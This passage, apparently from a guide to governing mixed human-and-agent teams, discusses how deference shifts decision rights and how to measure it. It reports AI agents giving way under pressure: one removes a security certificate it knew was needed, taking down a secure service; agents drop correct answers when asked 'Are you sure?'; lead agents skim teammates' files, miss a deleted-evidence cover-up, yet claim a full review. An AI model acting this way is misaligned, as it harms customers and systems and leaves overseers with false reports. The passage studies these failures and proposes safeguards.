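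In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6-Sol determined that no replacement existed and that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but it removed the certificate anyway, which took down the secure service. An accusation from someone in authority did the most harm of the kinds of pressure that Mao and colleagues compared.

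Two safeguards reduced damage in tests on GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3. Requiring agents to cite new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work cut the share of runs with damage from 42% to 13%. Software that blocked irreversible actions when an agent appeared to be giving way cut it to 11%.

Even a question can make an agent back down. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models trained to satisfy people learn to treat a request to reconsider as a sign that they were wrong. Checking an agent by asking "Are you sure?" may therefore lead it to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

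### What deference does to a decision right

Deference can move a decision right to someone else even when the written role stays the same. If Joan approves whatever the assessment agent recommends, the agent is in effect deciding on refunds above £50. If the assessment agent changes its decision whenever Marta sounds doubtful, Marta is deciding claims that belong to another team. Joan would still be recorded in the log as the decision-maker in the first case, and the agent in the second.

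When people and agents defer to each other, the outcome may be one that nobody chose. Suppose the assessment agent rightly approves a claim, and Karim, who has no opinion yet, asks whether it is sure. The agent takes this as criticism and refuses the claim. Karim assumes it has found a problem and accepts the refusal, so the customer loses a refund that neither of them had a reason to withhold.

The team can prevent this by making the agent record its decision and evidence before anyone questions it, and by requiring new evidence to reverse the decision. In disputed cases, Karim should write down his own answer before he reads the agent's. He could also replace "Are you sure?" with a question that has a factual answer, such as "Which photograph shows the crack?"

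### Signs a team can measure

Informal influence leaves traces, and the refund team already keeps most of the records it needs to find them:

| Sign | How to measure it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One member's proposals pass unchanged | Share of each member's proposals that pass without amendment | That member prepares well |
| Other agents copy one agent | How often its wording or methods reappear in later cases | Its method is the best available |
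| People rarely overrule an agent | Share of its recommendations that people reject | The agent is usually right |
| Decisions happen outside the record | Ask role-holders whom they consulted before a sample of decisions | They wanted expert advice |

None of these signs proves much without a check on the results. Suppose an agent makes 400 recommendations, eight of them wrong, and Joan overrules eight. She may have caught every error, or she may have rejected eight good recommendations and let every error through. Her overrule rate is 2% either way, so the team has to check which recommendations she rejected. If Ruth's proposals always pass unchanged but the circle has to reverse many of them later, her colleagues are probably giving way to her. This is a particular risk under consent, because people who go along with the group look the same as people who have no objection.

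Karim could test how agents copy each other by having one use a harmless but unusual phrase in its notes, then searching for the phrase in other agents' work a week later. Any shortcut in those notes could spread the same way.

Recording what members read before they agreed also helps. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) points out that a lead agent that weighs its colleagues' material and agrees can write the same report as one that merely counts their votes, so only a log of what the agent opened can tell the two apart. Wu and colleagues kept such logs while models reviewed the work of sixteen teammates, one of whom had deleted evidence of a forbidden change. In 74% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 opened only some of the files, didn't report the deletion and still made a claim about all sixteen. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened every file. The retailer could keep the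 same record for Joan to see whether she opens the photograph before she approves a claim.

Software can't detect the deference that Lee found at CashCo, so someone has to ask about it. Each month Karim could pick ten decisions that belonged to Joan and ask her whom she spoke to first. If she consulted Ruth about eight of them, the team should find out whether she needed Ruth's knowledge or Ruth's permission. Ruth shouldn't turn any of these figures into targets. If she praised Joan for overruling agents often, Joan could easily raise the number by rejecting good recommendations.

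### Which findings about influence apply to agents

| Finding about people | Verdict for agents |
|---|---|
| A few people take part in far more decisions than the rest | Untested as a finding about agents, though a coordinator agent that handles every case has this position by design |
| Employees keep deferring to former managers | Applies only to the people in the team, but titles in an agent's instructions can have a similar effect |
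| Constantly pointing out who may decide what is tiring | Applies only to the people in the team, and software can do part of the work |
| People break rules more often after seeing others do it | Appears in agents from a partly different cause, since they need a working example or a sign of permission but no wish to fit in |
| Group support makes an unsafe request harder to refuse | Appears in some models, but the cause is untested |
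| Subordinates give way to someone in authority | Appears in agents from a different cause, probably training, so they need a rule about evidence more than reassurance |
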